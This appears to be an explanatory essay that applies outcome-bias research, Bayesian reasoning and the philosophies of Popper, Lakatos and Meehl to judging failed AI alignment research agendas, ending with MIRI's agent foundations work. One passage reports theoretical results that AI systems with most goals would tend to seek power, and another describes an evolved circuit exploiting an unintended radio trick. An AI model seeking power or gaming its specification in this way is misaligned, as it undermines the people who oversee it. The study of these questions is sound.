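# Whether "it was a reasonable bet at the time" makes alignment research agendas unfalsifiable

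## Judging a research bet by what was known when it was made

AI alignment research studies how to get AI systems to act as their makers and users intend. Its hardest questions concern systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Nobody could build such a system when the field took shape in the 2000s and 2010s, so researchers had to base their work on guesses about what one would look like. The field developed as a collection of research agendas, which are programmes of work that each have a stated problem, a method and a reason to expect that the results will help make AI safe.

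That reason nearly always depends on an assumption about future AI. A theorem about ideally rational agents is useful if real systems end up resembling them, or if engineers can build systems that do. A theory of how to shape the drives of a brain-like learner is useful if AI learns the way brains do. An agenda's applicability condition is what has to be true of future AI for the agenda's results to be useful. Ten years ago, well-informed people disagreed about which conditions would hold.

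Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, gives some good examples in his critical history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people in every area) mostly believed it would need some kind of body. One team worked on a huge game world named Gaia, in which virtual creatures were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other. The company paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. Meanwhile Paul Christiano, an influential alignment theorist, was telling colleagues to plan for "prosaic" AGI, which engineers would reach by scaling up known machine-learning methods without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Some critics held that nobody could do meaningful work before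 knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and others that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible.

Then language models became the dominant kind of AI. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous quantity of it, and developers then train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, until it works as an assistant. Alignment researchers now had something to experiment on. The AI company Anthropic wrote in its first paper, which Ngo quotes, that researchers had once had an excuse for speculative work, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation", but no longer did.

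Some of the old worries also shrank. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check, points out in a comment on Ngo's essay that AI could have come without readable text that roughly narrates its thinking. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attributes a fall in its author's estimate of the danger mainly to the properties of language models and to progress in aligning them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is a useful corrective because it separates worries that researchers have dealt with, worries that turned out to be mistaken and worries that nobody has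 run into yet. An agenda aimed at the last group hasn't failed, even if it has become unfashionable.

Other agendas did lose their subject. When that happens, supporters can offer the ex-ante defence, the claim that a failed agenda was a reasonable bet given what people knew when they chose it. They usually also describe an unrealized world, a way AI could have developed but didn't, in which the agenda's applicability condition would have held and the work would have been useful.

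### A good bet can lose

The defence is right that a research bet can be reasonable even if it will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher in 2014 has to choose between two agendas. The design agenda helps only if future AI is a reasoner that engineers have designed explicitly. The researcher thinks this has a 30% chance of happening and that, if it does, the agenda has a 20% chance of solving an important problem. The scaling agenda helps in the other 70% of cases but has only a 5% chance of solving an equally important problem there. The design agenda therefore succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, and the scaling agenda with probability 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. The researcher should pick the design agenda, even though it has a 94% chance of failing.

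People who judge a decision ex post, knowing how it turned out, can condemn a choice that was correct, and they are bad at setting that knowledge aside. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated fifteen medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students who read that the operation succeeded gave the decision 0.85 on average. When the same students read elsewhere in the questionnaire that the man had died, they gave it −0.05. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. It might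 have been larger if many of the students hadn't remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, though those seven had shown the bias too.

Raters might suspect that a physician knew more than the story stated, so a later experiment used money and a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated decisions on a scale from 30 to −30. A man who passed up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. A man who kept the sure $200 got 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. This second effect matters for research agendas because people who judge an abandoned line of work usually know how its rivals turned out.

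Baron and Hershey tried to explain the bias by attention, suggesting that a death on the operating table might make the risk of death seem a weightier argument. They had 41 people rate the importance of the arguments on each side, and found the expected shift for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about medical tests. In another version, 29 people also predicted how competent the physician would be in future. Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes relevant, and the remaining ratings still favoured physicians whose outcomes were good, though only by about 3 points on each scale.

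The last experiment tested the bias in a case where the worse decision had the better outcome. Each of 111 students in a class on decision-making imagined a partner who picks a deck of cards for both of them, and each person wins $20 if the card drawn is red. One deck is half red, and the other has an unknown mix. In one version the partner draws from the unknown deck, loses, and switches to the half-red deck. That is sensible, since a black card is some evidence that the unknown deck is short of red ones. In another version the partner draws from the unknown deck, wins, and switches anyway, ignoring evidence that the deck favors red. The students tended to prefer the partner who made the worse decision. After the win, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

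These samples were small, but the effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart-surgery story to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision scored 1.78 when the patient lived and 0.68 when he died. Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these people thought outcomes should count. Only 44 said they shouldn't, and even they rated the successes higher. Aiyer and colleagues also describe a trial that suggests researchers judge each other's work this way. Peer reviewers recommended a fabricated manuscript more often when its result was positive than when an otherwise identical version found no effect.

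Baron and Hershey's findings are harder to apply to alignment because they told their raters everything the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and nobody judging a research agenda knows that much. Baron and Hershey themselves say that when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, the outcome is fair evidence about it, and that judging by outcomes makes most sense when decision-makers have a motive to deceive. A failure should therefore count for more against a researcher who left no record of the reasons for a choice than against one who wrote them down.

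Researchers can also learn from outcomes what to do next. Marks, who would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, accepts in the exchange with Ngo that people who follow this policy today should stop if it had bad consequences. A researcher can agree with that without conceding that the original choice was foolish.

### Too many worlds to choose from

Ngo complains that people in the field have had too much freedom in choosing their scenarios. There are many ways the future could go, and many ways the past could have gone if a given group had stayed out of it. Someone who wants to do a piece of research because it is prestigious, well paid, or a way to matter can search these possibilities until they find some in which the research helps, without necessarily feeling dishonest. Ngo thinks this happened on a large scale inside the AI companies, where researchers justified work that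 made AI more capable by saying that worse things would have happened otherwise.

Ngo's main example is the "compute overhang", the idea that if computing hardware piles up faster than AI developers use it, a later advance could spread across all the spare hardware at once and make AI dangerously better in a short time. Some people concluded that it was safer to push AI forward early, to use up the spare hardware. Christiano argued similarly that if AI agents are weak only because few people have worked on them, that neglect is "dry tinder", and investing more now will slow progress later.

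A defender of this argument can say the early push worked if progress later slows down, and can still say so if progress speeds up, by claiming that it would have been more abrupt without the push. Ngo remarks that the argument in some sense "remains unfalsifiable", since one can always construct a counterfactual worse than the present.

Yet although the comparison with an imaginary past can't be tested, one of its premises can, and Ngo goes on to use evidence against it rather well. The overhang argument assumes that hardware would eventually hold AI back. But progress in AI has since drawn in so much capital that the supply of hardware is growing fast; AI investment made up 39% of the growth of US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. Some of the same people also now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI without needing more hardware. If they are right,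 hardware was never going to be the limit. Marks, who defends much of the work that Ngo criticises, agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

For the rest, Ngo proposes a stricter rule in the comments. The field should treat appeals to really hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalization by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising a boss. One commenter agreed that rationalization is probably common but objected that there is no great alternative to reasoning about what would happen otherwise, and that a norm this strict would rule out too many good strategies. The objection seems right, because every choice of research agenda involves a counterfactual, including choices Ngo approves of. Applying the rule also means judging the person instead of the bet, and people can make good bets for bad reasons.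 Ngo partly concedes this about the old claim that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ngo writes that it may have been good reasoning at the time, but that people who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer its use on language models, and they weren't.

Another of Ngo's proposals is easier to accept. Under it, people would state the cruxes of their decisions, the beliefs that would change their minds if false, and then say publicly when a crux fails or when they have replaced it.

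### How much a failure tells an outsider

Some arithmetic shows why stating things beforehand matters so much. The numbers are again only an illustration. Call a bet good if the agenda had a fair chance of working in the world it was meant for, and bad if it would have come to nothing there too. An outsider who can't tell which it was starts at even odds. Then a different kind of AI arrives, one for which neither sort of agenda would have been any use, and the agenda duly fails. Bayes's rule gives the new odds:

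odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the bet was good ÷ probability of the evidence if the bet was bad)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the world that came about, the agenda was certain to fail whether the bet was good or bad, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds stay even. Neither a critic who points to the failure nor a supporter who explains that the wrong world came about has shown anything about the quality of the bet. The supporter's explanation may be true, but it would be just as true of an agenda that never had a chance.

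Suppose the agenda also had a milestone due by a given year whether the bet was good or bad, such as a proof of some result or a program that works on a toy problem. Suppose too that a good bet reaches it with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If the agenda misses the milestone, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.375, and the probability that the bet was good falls from 50% to about 27%. If the agenda reaches it, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, and the probability rises from 50% to about 78%. A second miss, on an independent milestone with the same numbers, would lower the probability from 27% to about 12%.

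This all depends on someone setting the milestone in advance. Suppose that supporters explain after the miss that the problem was harder than it looked, and that even a good agenda had only a 0.3 chance. The ratio becomes 0.7 ÷ 0.8 and the probability falls only to about 47%, so the miss is now only weak evidence against the agenda. The remedy is an advance prediction, a dated public statement of what people will observe, made before they know the outcome. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a test for whole research programmes around a similar demand.

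### Taking the defence apart

"It was a reasonable bet" bundles several claims together, and an outsider can get further with some of them than with others.

One is the probability of the unrealized world. In the example of the 2014 researcher, the design agenda beats the scaling agenda only if explicitly designed reasoners have a probability above 20%. At 10%, the researcher should have chosen the scaling agenda. The defence therefore needs a number, or at least a range, and it matters a great deal whether anyone wrote it down at the time, as happened in 2017 with some credences about the mathematical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). What actually happened is also evidence, at least against overconfident forecasts. If one forecaster gave the unrealized world 95% and another gave it 50%, they left 5% and 50% for everything else, so the outcome favours the second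 forecaster by ten to one. A single such outcome is hardly evidence against a claimed 30%, and a critic would need to pool many forecasts, such as those some research funders record.

We can also judge how useful the agenda would have been if its assumptions were true, by asking what an engineer in that world would have done with the results. Sometimes the answer counts against the agenda even without hindsight. Christiano once proposed to build capable and safe AI by combining many copies of a system that imitates people. Ngo, following the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects that this hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies. If the objection is sound, it applies even if the copies work exactly as Christiano hoped.

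Progress on the agenda's own terms is the easiest part to check, because it can be compared with the milestones. Mathematicians can prove theorems about designed reasoners whether or not anyone builds one. If ten years of work produced little of what its supporters had predicted, the arrival of language models doesn't explain that, unless money or people left because of them.

The alternatives given up are harder to assess, partly because they leave little trace. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague works on systems of many interacting agents, says in the comments that in early 2023 the group discussed several obvious ways to make language models more capable, chose not to write them up, and got roughly no credit for it. Sometimes, though, an experiment can provide evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect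 if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a feedback-trained model of 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The researcher Beth Barnes cautions that the small model had probably overfitted to those raters. They haven't settled the question, but a laboratory could test it.

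The views informed opponents held at the time are also good evidence, because hindsight can't have influenced them. A commenter reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies' approach, had liked an early paper on training with human feedback. Ngo called this surprising and moved a little towards the view that the work "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight". Another reader then pointed out that Yudkowsky had been praising a follow-up paper, mainly because its authors had measured how far they could push the method before it failed, so his praise is weaker support for the bet as a whole.

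A last check is to add up the probabilities used to defend different agendas, which requires no historical evidence. Someone might defend three failed agendas on three occasions by saying that explicitly designed reasoners had a 40% chance, brain-like learners 40%, and creatures evolved in game worlds 35%. Each figure sounds modest, but they total 115% even before counting the language models that actually arrived. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't sum to more than 100%, so at least one of the defences uses an inflated number.

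The check works only if the worlds exclude one another, and some may not, because developers combine methods. A language model that has also had reinforcement learning, for example, belongs to two futures that people used to discuss separately. The probabilities must also come from one person, or from one funder who accepts all three defences, because three researchers who each favour a different future are merely disagreeing. The check does not count against the portfolio argument, which holds that a field should spread its work over several assumptions about future AI and expect some of it to be of no use. A funder can coherently give ten worlds a 10% chance each, but must then explain why every agenda was worth funding at 10%, which is much harder than explaining it at 40%.

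Ngo finds much the same error in the overhang arguments and calls it the "bottleneck of the gaps". People defended speeding up algorithms, investment, or public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would ultimately limit progress. Ngo writes that the limiting factor became "whatever some safety person hasn't decided to work on yet".

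## Lakatos's test for research programmes, and whether it can say when to stop

Ngo calls the overhang argument unfalsifiable, a term that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1934, Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if its supporters will name, in advance, an observation that would make them give it up. His model was Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that starlight bends as it passes the Sun. Astronomers tested this prediction during an eclipse in 1919. *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, quotes a passage in which Popper says that the impressive thing about the test was the risk. Finding no effect would have refuted the theory, and Popper thought everybody before Einstein would have expected that result. He contrasted this with psychological theories whose supporters could take almost any human behaviour as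 confirmation.

Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, reduce Popper's position to three rules: a theory that nobody could falsify isn't scientific, scientists should reject a theory once observation has falsified it, and they may not save it with ad hoc assumptions, meaning ones introduced only to explain away a failure. The ex-ante defence does badly under these rules. After an agenda has failed, its supporters point out that the wrong kind of AI arrived, which looks like the kind of rescue Popper wanted to ban.

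But the rules are too strict, for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed in 1906 and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later developed. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, set it out while defending the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Popper's reasoning, where T is a theory and O an observation, runs:

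If T, then O. Not O. Therefore, not T.

Hardly any theory predicts anything by itself, though. Scientists also need auxiliary assumptions about their instruments, the starting conditions and everything else that might interfere. The argument is really:

T, A1, A2, …, An together imply O. O is false, so at least one of T, A1, A2, …, An is false.

A failed prediction alone never shows whether the theory or an assumption used with it is wrong. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. They proposed that an unknown planet was responsible rather than blaming Newton's laws, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This was just as logically possible, but the planet didn't exist, and Newton's theory was at fault.

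The same holds for the design agenda from the earlier example, which helps only if engineers design future AI explicitly. Its supporters in 2014 might have expected engineers to be using their results by now. That expectation depended on the agenda's central idea, the arrival of the right kind of AI, money and time. When it fails, supporters are as entitled to blame the kind of AI that arrived as critics are to blame the central idea.

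### Standards for a rescue

Imre Lakatos assumed that scientists try to rescue their theories, and asked which rescues are respectable. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 BBC radio talk, he argued that Popper's falsifiability criterion doesn't account for how tenaciously scientists hold on to their theories. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew that it didn't properly explain the Moon's motion. If Popper had asked Newtonians what would make them abandon the theory, some would have been as unable to answer as a Marxist.

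Lakatos therefore judged research programmes, long series of theories that share a hard core. The hard core is the set of claims that supporters have decided not to blame when a prediction fails. For Newtonians, it was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. They surrounded it with a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as how the atmosphere refracts light or how many planets there are, and changed those assumptions whenever a prediction failed.

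A good programme also has what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving the belt. *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* illustrates this with Newton, who began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. That model violated his own third law, so in the next one both bodies moved around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets that didn't attract each other, replaced the points with balls, made the balls spin and wobble, and then let the planets attract each other. Newton knew that the early models were false and roughly how to replace them, so a critic would have achieved nothing by objecting that the Sun isn't a point. Alignment researchers who study a toy problem can answer critics in the same way, provided they have a plan for getting from the toy problem to the real one.

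When supporters change a programme's protective belt, they produce a new version of its theory. Lakatos calls the series of versions theoretically progressive if each one predicts some novel fact that the previous one didn't, and empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of those predictions. A programme is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos requires new predictions at every step but confirmation only now and then, so that supporters have time to work through a run of defeats.

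A rescue can therefore be ad hoc in three ways. First, the new version may predict nothing new. When observations contradicted Niels Bohr's formula for the light that two-atom molecules emit, his followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which only made the formula fit the data. Second, the new version may make new predictions that all fail, as happened to a theory of radiation that Bohr and two colleagues published in 1924. Third, the new predictions may succeed but come from a patch unrelated to the programme's plan. Lakatos thought much of social psychology consisted of such patches.

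Deciding what counts as novel is harder. Lakatos requires a fact that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible, so someone who thinks all swans are white gains nothing by finding another white swan. But he also allows people to recognise novelty long afterwards. Johann Balmer had found a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum well before Bohr's theory implied it. Lakatos argues that Bohr still predicted something new, because Balmer's formula was about the lines, while Bohr's theory was about energy levels inside the atom. That may be fair to Bohr, but the same argument lets supporters of almost any programme redescribe an old fact as a new one.

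A dated advance prediction leaves less room for fitting a theory to the result afterwards. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes objected that dates shouldn't matter, because evidence supports a theory to the same degree whenever it turns up. They would be right if the theory stayed fixed, but people who already know a result can choose their assumptions to fit it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether they did, and don't need to if the prediction came first.

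### A comet and the weight of chlorine

Lakatos's favourite example of a novel fact was the return of Halley's comet. When Newton's theory appeared, many people took comets for warnings from God, and Johannes Kepler had held that they travel in straight lines. In Newton's theory, some comets move in ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley worked out the orbit of a comet that had appeared in 1682 and predicted that it would return around 1758. It did, after both Newton and Halley had died. Lakatos greatly exaggerates when he says in the radio talk that Halley calculated the return to the minute, since Halley gave little more than the year. The prediction was still risky, because nobody who thought that comets were warnings or travelled in straight lines had any reason to expect this one in 1758.

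The history of William Prout's hypothesis is messier and a better guide to the problem of failed agendas. Prout, a physician, proposed in 1815 that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole number if hydrogen's is 1. Chlorine's atomic weight came out at about 35.5. Prout's supporters replied that the samples must be impure. They could have dismissed any fractional weight this way. But according to Lakatos, they set out to show that the purification methods of the day were faulty, and discredited one method after another.

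Settling the question still took about a century. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the hypothesis unfounded. The Swiss chemist Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac accepted Stas's measurements but answered that imperfect experimental methods might still explain them. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were really averages. He was right about that, but the theories he built on it were wrong. Ernest Rutherford's school established only after 1910 that one element can consist of atoms with different masses and the same chemistry. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass of roughly 35 and a quarter have a mass of roughly 37, so the average is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. The samples were therefore impure in a sense, but no chemical process of the time could have purified them.

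Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. It would be too generous to read this as advice never to give up a programme.

Lakatos picked a programme that turned out to be right, and people who know that Prout's supporters won will tend to overrate their judgement, much as Baron and Hershey's students overrated surgeons whose patients lived. Lakatos also admits that the idea that saved the hypothesis was a by-product of a distant research programme, and that Prout's followers would never have thought of looking for a physical way to separate the atoms. The neat version of the story is partly his own construction. He concedes in footnotes that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36.

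### "Why not wait a little longer?"

If a programme can look hopeless in 1860 and triumph after 1910, it is hard to see when anyone should stop. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, made this objection in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). He points out that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit. But one can ask of any limit, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", as Lakatos himself had asked people who reject a theory at its first failure. Without a limit, Feyerabend concludes, the standards are a "verbal ornament".

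Lakatos replies that Feyerabend confuses appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. He holds that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival overtakes it, but they may not deny its poor public record. In his words, "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". The scores of rival programmes should always be on display. Lakatos adds that this freedom is more limited than it seems, because journal editors should refuse papers that merely restate a degenerating programme or explain away its failures, and research foundations should refuse the programme money.

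This answers only part of the objection. Lakatos has moved the decision from the researcher to the funder, but the funder still needs to know when to stop funding. Lakatos also wants people to protect young programmes from powerful rivals, sometimes for decades, and offers only common sense for telling a slow programme from a failed one. So Feyerabend is right that the test can't be used to decide when to stop.

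Lakatos's test does forbid people to hide a failed prediction, or to present an explanation they found afterwards as if it had been part of the theory all along. So Feyerabend is wrong if he means that the test forbids nothing. Supporters of a failed agenda may say that they made a long-shot bet, that it has gone badly so far and that they want to continue, but they may not claim that it has gone well.

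### Earning the right to a rescue

The American psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a condition that needs no time limit, because it looks at a theory's past. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) argues that it is rational to protect a theory only if it "already has money in the bank, an impressive track record". A theory builds this record by predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false, which means the denominator of the likelihood ratio has to be small.

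Meehl's condition helps with Duhem's problem. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, an exposition of these ideas, explains that a record of successful predictions may justify protecting a theory because it suggests that the hard core is close to the truth. When a prediction fails, the fault is then more likely to lie in the belt. Newtonians who went looking for an unseen planet in the 1840s could point to the predicted return of Halley's comet, among many other successes, so they had better grounds for blaming an auxiliary assumption than someone whose theory had never predicted anything. Even when a theory has an excellent record, though, the fault can lie in the core, as it did with Mercury's orbit.

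Some successful predictions give a research programme very little support. Lakatos cites an earlier paper in which Meehl observed that better experiments make it harder for theories in physics to pass a test and easier for theories in psychology. Physicists often predict a particular number, and a more precise instrument is more likely to show that the number is wrong. Psychologists often predict only that two groups will differ, and enough data will show a difference between almost any two groups. An alignment agenda has the same weakness if its supporters predict only that their method will improve some score. They run a much greater risk of being wrong if they predict the size of the improvement, or predict that their method will beat a simpler one that other researchers would have tried anyway.

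Meehl offers his condition as a guideline for defending a theory in trouble, so it does not apply to the decision to start an agenda. If it did, it would rule out nearly every alignment agenda, since few start with any record of success, and it would contradict Lakatos's leniency towards young programmes. But when supporters want others to discount a failure and keep funding the work, it is fair to ask what the agenda has got right so far.

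Sometimes an agenda has no record because nobody has been able to test it. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that Lakatos's two categories don't cover this case, and adds a third. A programme is stagnant if outside constraints keep researchers from making the observations that would show whether it is any good. Branahl's main examples come from fundamental physics. String theory, which treats particles as vibrating strings, shows why the category might be useful. Johansson and Matsubara noted in 2009 that decades of heavy effort had produced no new testable predictions. The theory needs more dimensions than anyone has observed, so physicists assume that the extra ones are curled up too small to see. Johansson and Matsubara couldn't tell whether that assumption was ad hoc, because they couldn't tell whether anyone could ever test it independently.

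Many alignment researchers could say that they are in this position, since the AI they worry about doesn't exist yet. But Branahl's category applies only when experiments are missing, so it doesn't excuse all of them. Branahl says that nothing seriously prevents researchers from formulating new theories, so a shortage of theoretical ideas doesn't count as stagnation. By that standard, supporters of a mathematical agenda that has produced few of the theorems they expected can't blame the absence of advanced AI. The label also implies that the obstacle might go away. If the agenda was meant for a kind of AI that developers have moved away from, its supporters should be able to say what would bring that kind back.

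### Plans and theories

Unlike Newton's programme, an alignment agenda is a plan as well as a theory. People adopt it because they expect the work to make AI safer, and they can be wrong about that even if every theorem is correct. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true or at least as the best available, from pursuing it, which means thinking it worth working on. He held that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most problems, but may reasonably pursue a newer one that is solving them faster.

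Supporters of the ex-ante defence have to show only that the agenda's assumptions were worth pursuing, not that they were true. This makes the defence more plausible, but it also means the defence can expire, because the decision to pursue an agenda comes up again every time someone renews a grant or hires another researcher. Suppose the researcher who gave explicitly designed reasoners a 30% chance in 2014 gives them only 10% by 2020, and nothing else has changed. That is below the 20% that the design agenda needs to be the better choice, so the fact that it was reasonable to start the agenda in 2014 doesn't justify continuing it in 2020.

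A rival can also displace a plan just by being a better use of the same people and money. For scientific programmes, Lakatos thought there was an objective reason to eliminate one only when a rival explained everything it had explained and predicted more. Alignment researchers could wait forever for such a rival, since a new agenda usually doesn't explain the old one's successes and may not even address the same problem.

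The larger difficulty is that novel facts are scarce when the thing under study doesn't exist. In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compares the field to curing a disease that nobody has caught yet. Doctors couldn't collect data on such a disease or try drugs on it. Scientists normally check their models against the world, and engineers try a solution, see how it breaks and fix it. Shimi argues that alignment researchers can borrow both methods but lose most of their guarantees, because they have to reason by analogy from today's systems to future ones. They may also get only one chance to apply the solution. Language models have since given researchers far more to experiment on, but researchers still have to reason by analogy from models they can supervise to ones they can't.

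As a remedy, Shimi proposes borrowing from other fields as well, especially theoretical computer science, and spelling out how each kind of argument is supposed to work. One example is the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to certain planning problems. It takes exponentially long in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad cases are so rare and isolated that a little random noise in the input removes them. Shimi sees a similar pattern in work by Alex Turner and colleagues on whether AI systems would seek power. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, if you take any goal and shuffle which outcomes it rewards, most of the resulting goals favour gaining power. Harmless goals are rare, like the bad inputs to the simplex algorithm.

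No experiment on a future AI supports this argument, but Shimi can still say how it might fail. Developers might have a way of choosing goals that reliably finds the rare harmless ones, or they might choose from a smaller set in which harmless goals are common. Researchers can investigate both possibilities. So a theoretical agenda can be open to refutation before the AI it studies exists, if its supporters say which assumptions it depends on and what would show them to be false.

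Claims about unrealized worlds seem even harder to test, since nobody will ever observe one. Cosmologists who propose many universes face a similar complaint. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes (2019), in *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse*, think the strongest argument against the multiverse idea is that nobody may be able to falsify it, even in principle. They add that the idea would be stronger if it led to concrete predictions about our universe. Some physicists have suggested, for example, that a collision with another universe could have left a mark on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

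We can also check the historical record for evidence that an outcome was likely, even if it never happened. If explicitly designed reasoners really had a 30% chance in 2014, then capable engineers should have been trying to build them at the time, with some recent successes to encourage them, and well-informed people outside the agenda should have taken the possibility seriously.

### Four questions for a failed agenda

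Adapted to plans, Lakatos's test comes down to four questions:

1. What did the agenda's supporters predict, and when?
2. What did they change after a failure?
3. Did the change risk anything new?
4. Did they have a stopping rule?

The predictions can be about the agenda's own progress, such as a theorem by a certain year, or about the kind of AI that would arrive. Counting all of them matters because someone who makes fifty vague forecasts will get some right, and will probably remember those. An agenda gets no credit for predictions that everyone else was making too, such as that computers would get faster.

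We can't tell what changed without knowing what the hard core was, and people tend to describe the core differently once they know which parts have failed. Lakatos did this openly, and wrote that the "Proutian programme" wasn't Prout's own. That may be acceptable in a philosopher's history of chemistry, but it would ruin a test of the ex-ante defence, because a friendly historian could always find a core that survived. The safest source is what the supporters wrote at the time. If they abandoned the core, they started a new agenda, and its successes don't count for the old one.

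The easiest way to see whether a change risks anything is to compare possible replies. Suppose that supporters of the design agenda see language models come to dominate AI. They might say that their theory was always about intelligence in general. This implies nothing they didn't already believe, so they risk nothing by saying it. They might instead say that language models will come to reason like designed agents as they become more capable, and that researchers will find a particular structure inside them by a certain year. That prediction could turn out to be false, so it is a respectable way to rescue the theory, but it doesn't count in the theory's favor until someone finds the structure. Or they might start running safety tests on chatbots under the old name. The tests may be very useful, but they don't vindicate the design agenda unless its theory suggested them.

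A stopping rule is a result or date, named in advance, at which the researchers would give up the agenda. Popper asked for something close to this, and Lakatos objected that good scientists can't say what would make them abandon a good theory. His objection is weaker for plans. A Newtonian who named a refuting observation would have been promising to call the theory false, but researchers can stop working on an agenda without saying whether its ideas are true. They can publish what they have and let someone else pick it up, as Rutherford's school picked up Prout's idea.

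A stopping rule also doesn't have to meet Feyerabend's demand for a reason why the limit falls in one year and not the next. Waiting uses money and time that could go to other work, so a somewhat arbitrary limit can be better than none, as with any budget. Researchers may break their own rule for a good reason, as long as they say so. An agenda without a rule may still have been a good bet, since few scientists in any field write one down, but its supporters then have to show in some other way that there was a result they would have counted as failure.

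## MIRI's agent foundations work and the credences published in 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, made a bet similar to the design agenda in the earlier examples. It spent its first decade or so mostly arguing in public that advanced AI would be dangerous. In 2013 it switched to mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide, which its researchers called agent foundations, or highly reliable agent design (HRAD). The claim that this agenda was a reasonable bet at the time is easier for outsiders to check than most such claims, because a sceptical funder published estimates of its chances in 2017, years before language models came to dominate AI.

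*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) begins with an experiment in which a program that evolves circuit designs had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that gives off a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A machine smarter than its makers could find much stranger tricks, perhaps only after they had finished testing it. So Soares and Fallenstein want engineers to have a formal understanding of the system as well as tests, which means knowing exactly what problem it is meant to solve and exactly why it will solve it. Explaining why it will work has to wait until somebody has a working design, but they thought mathematicians could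 start specifying the problem straight away.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealized player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. The full tree is far too big to build, but the description gives programmers an ideal for their practical shortcuts to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that engineers often get things working before anyone has a theory, but argued that this order is too dangerous when a mistake could kill people.

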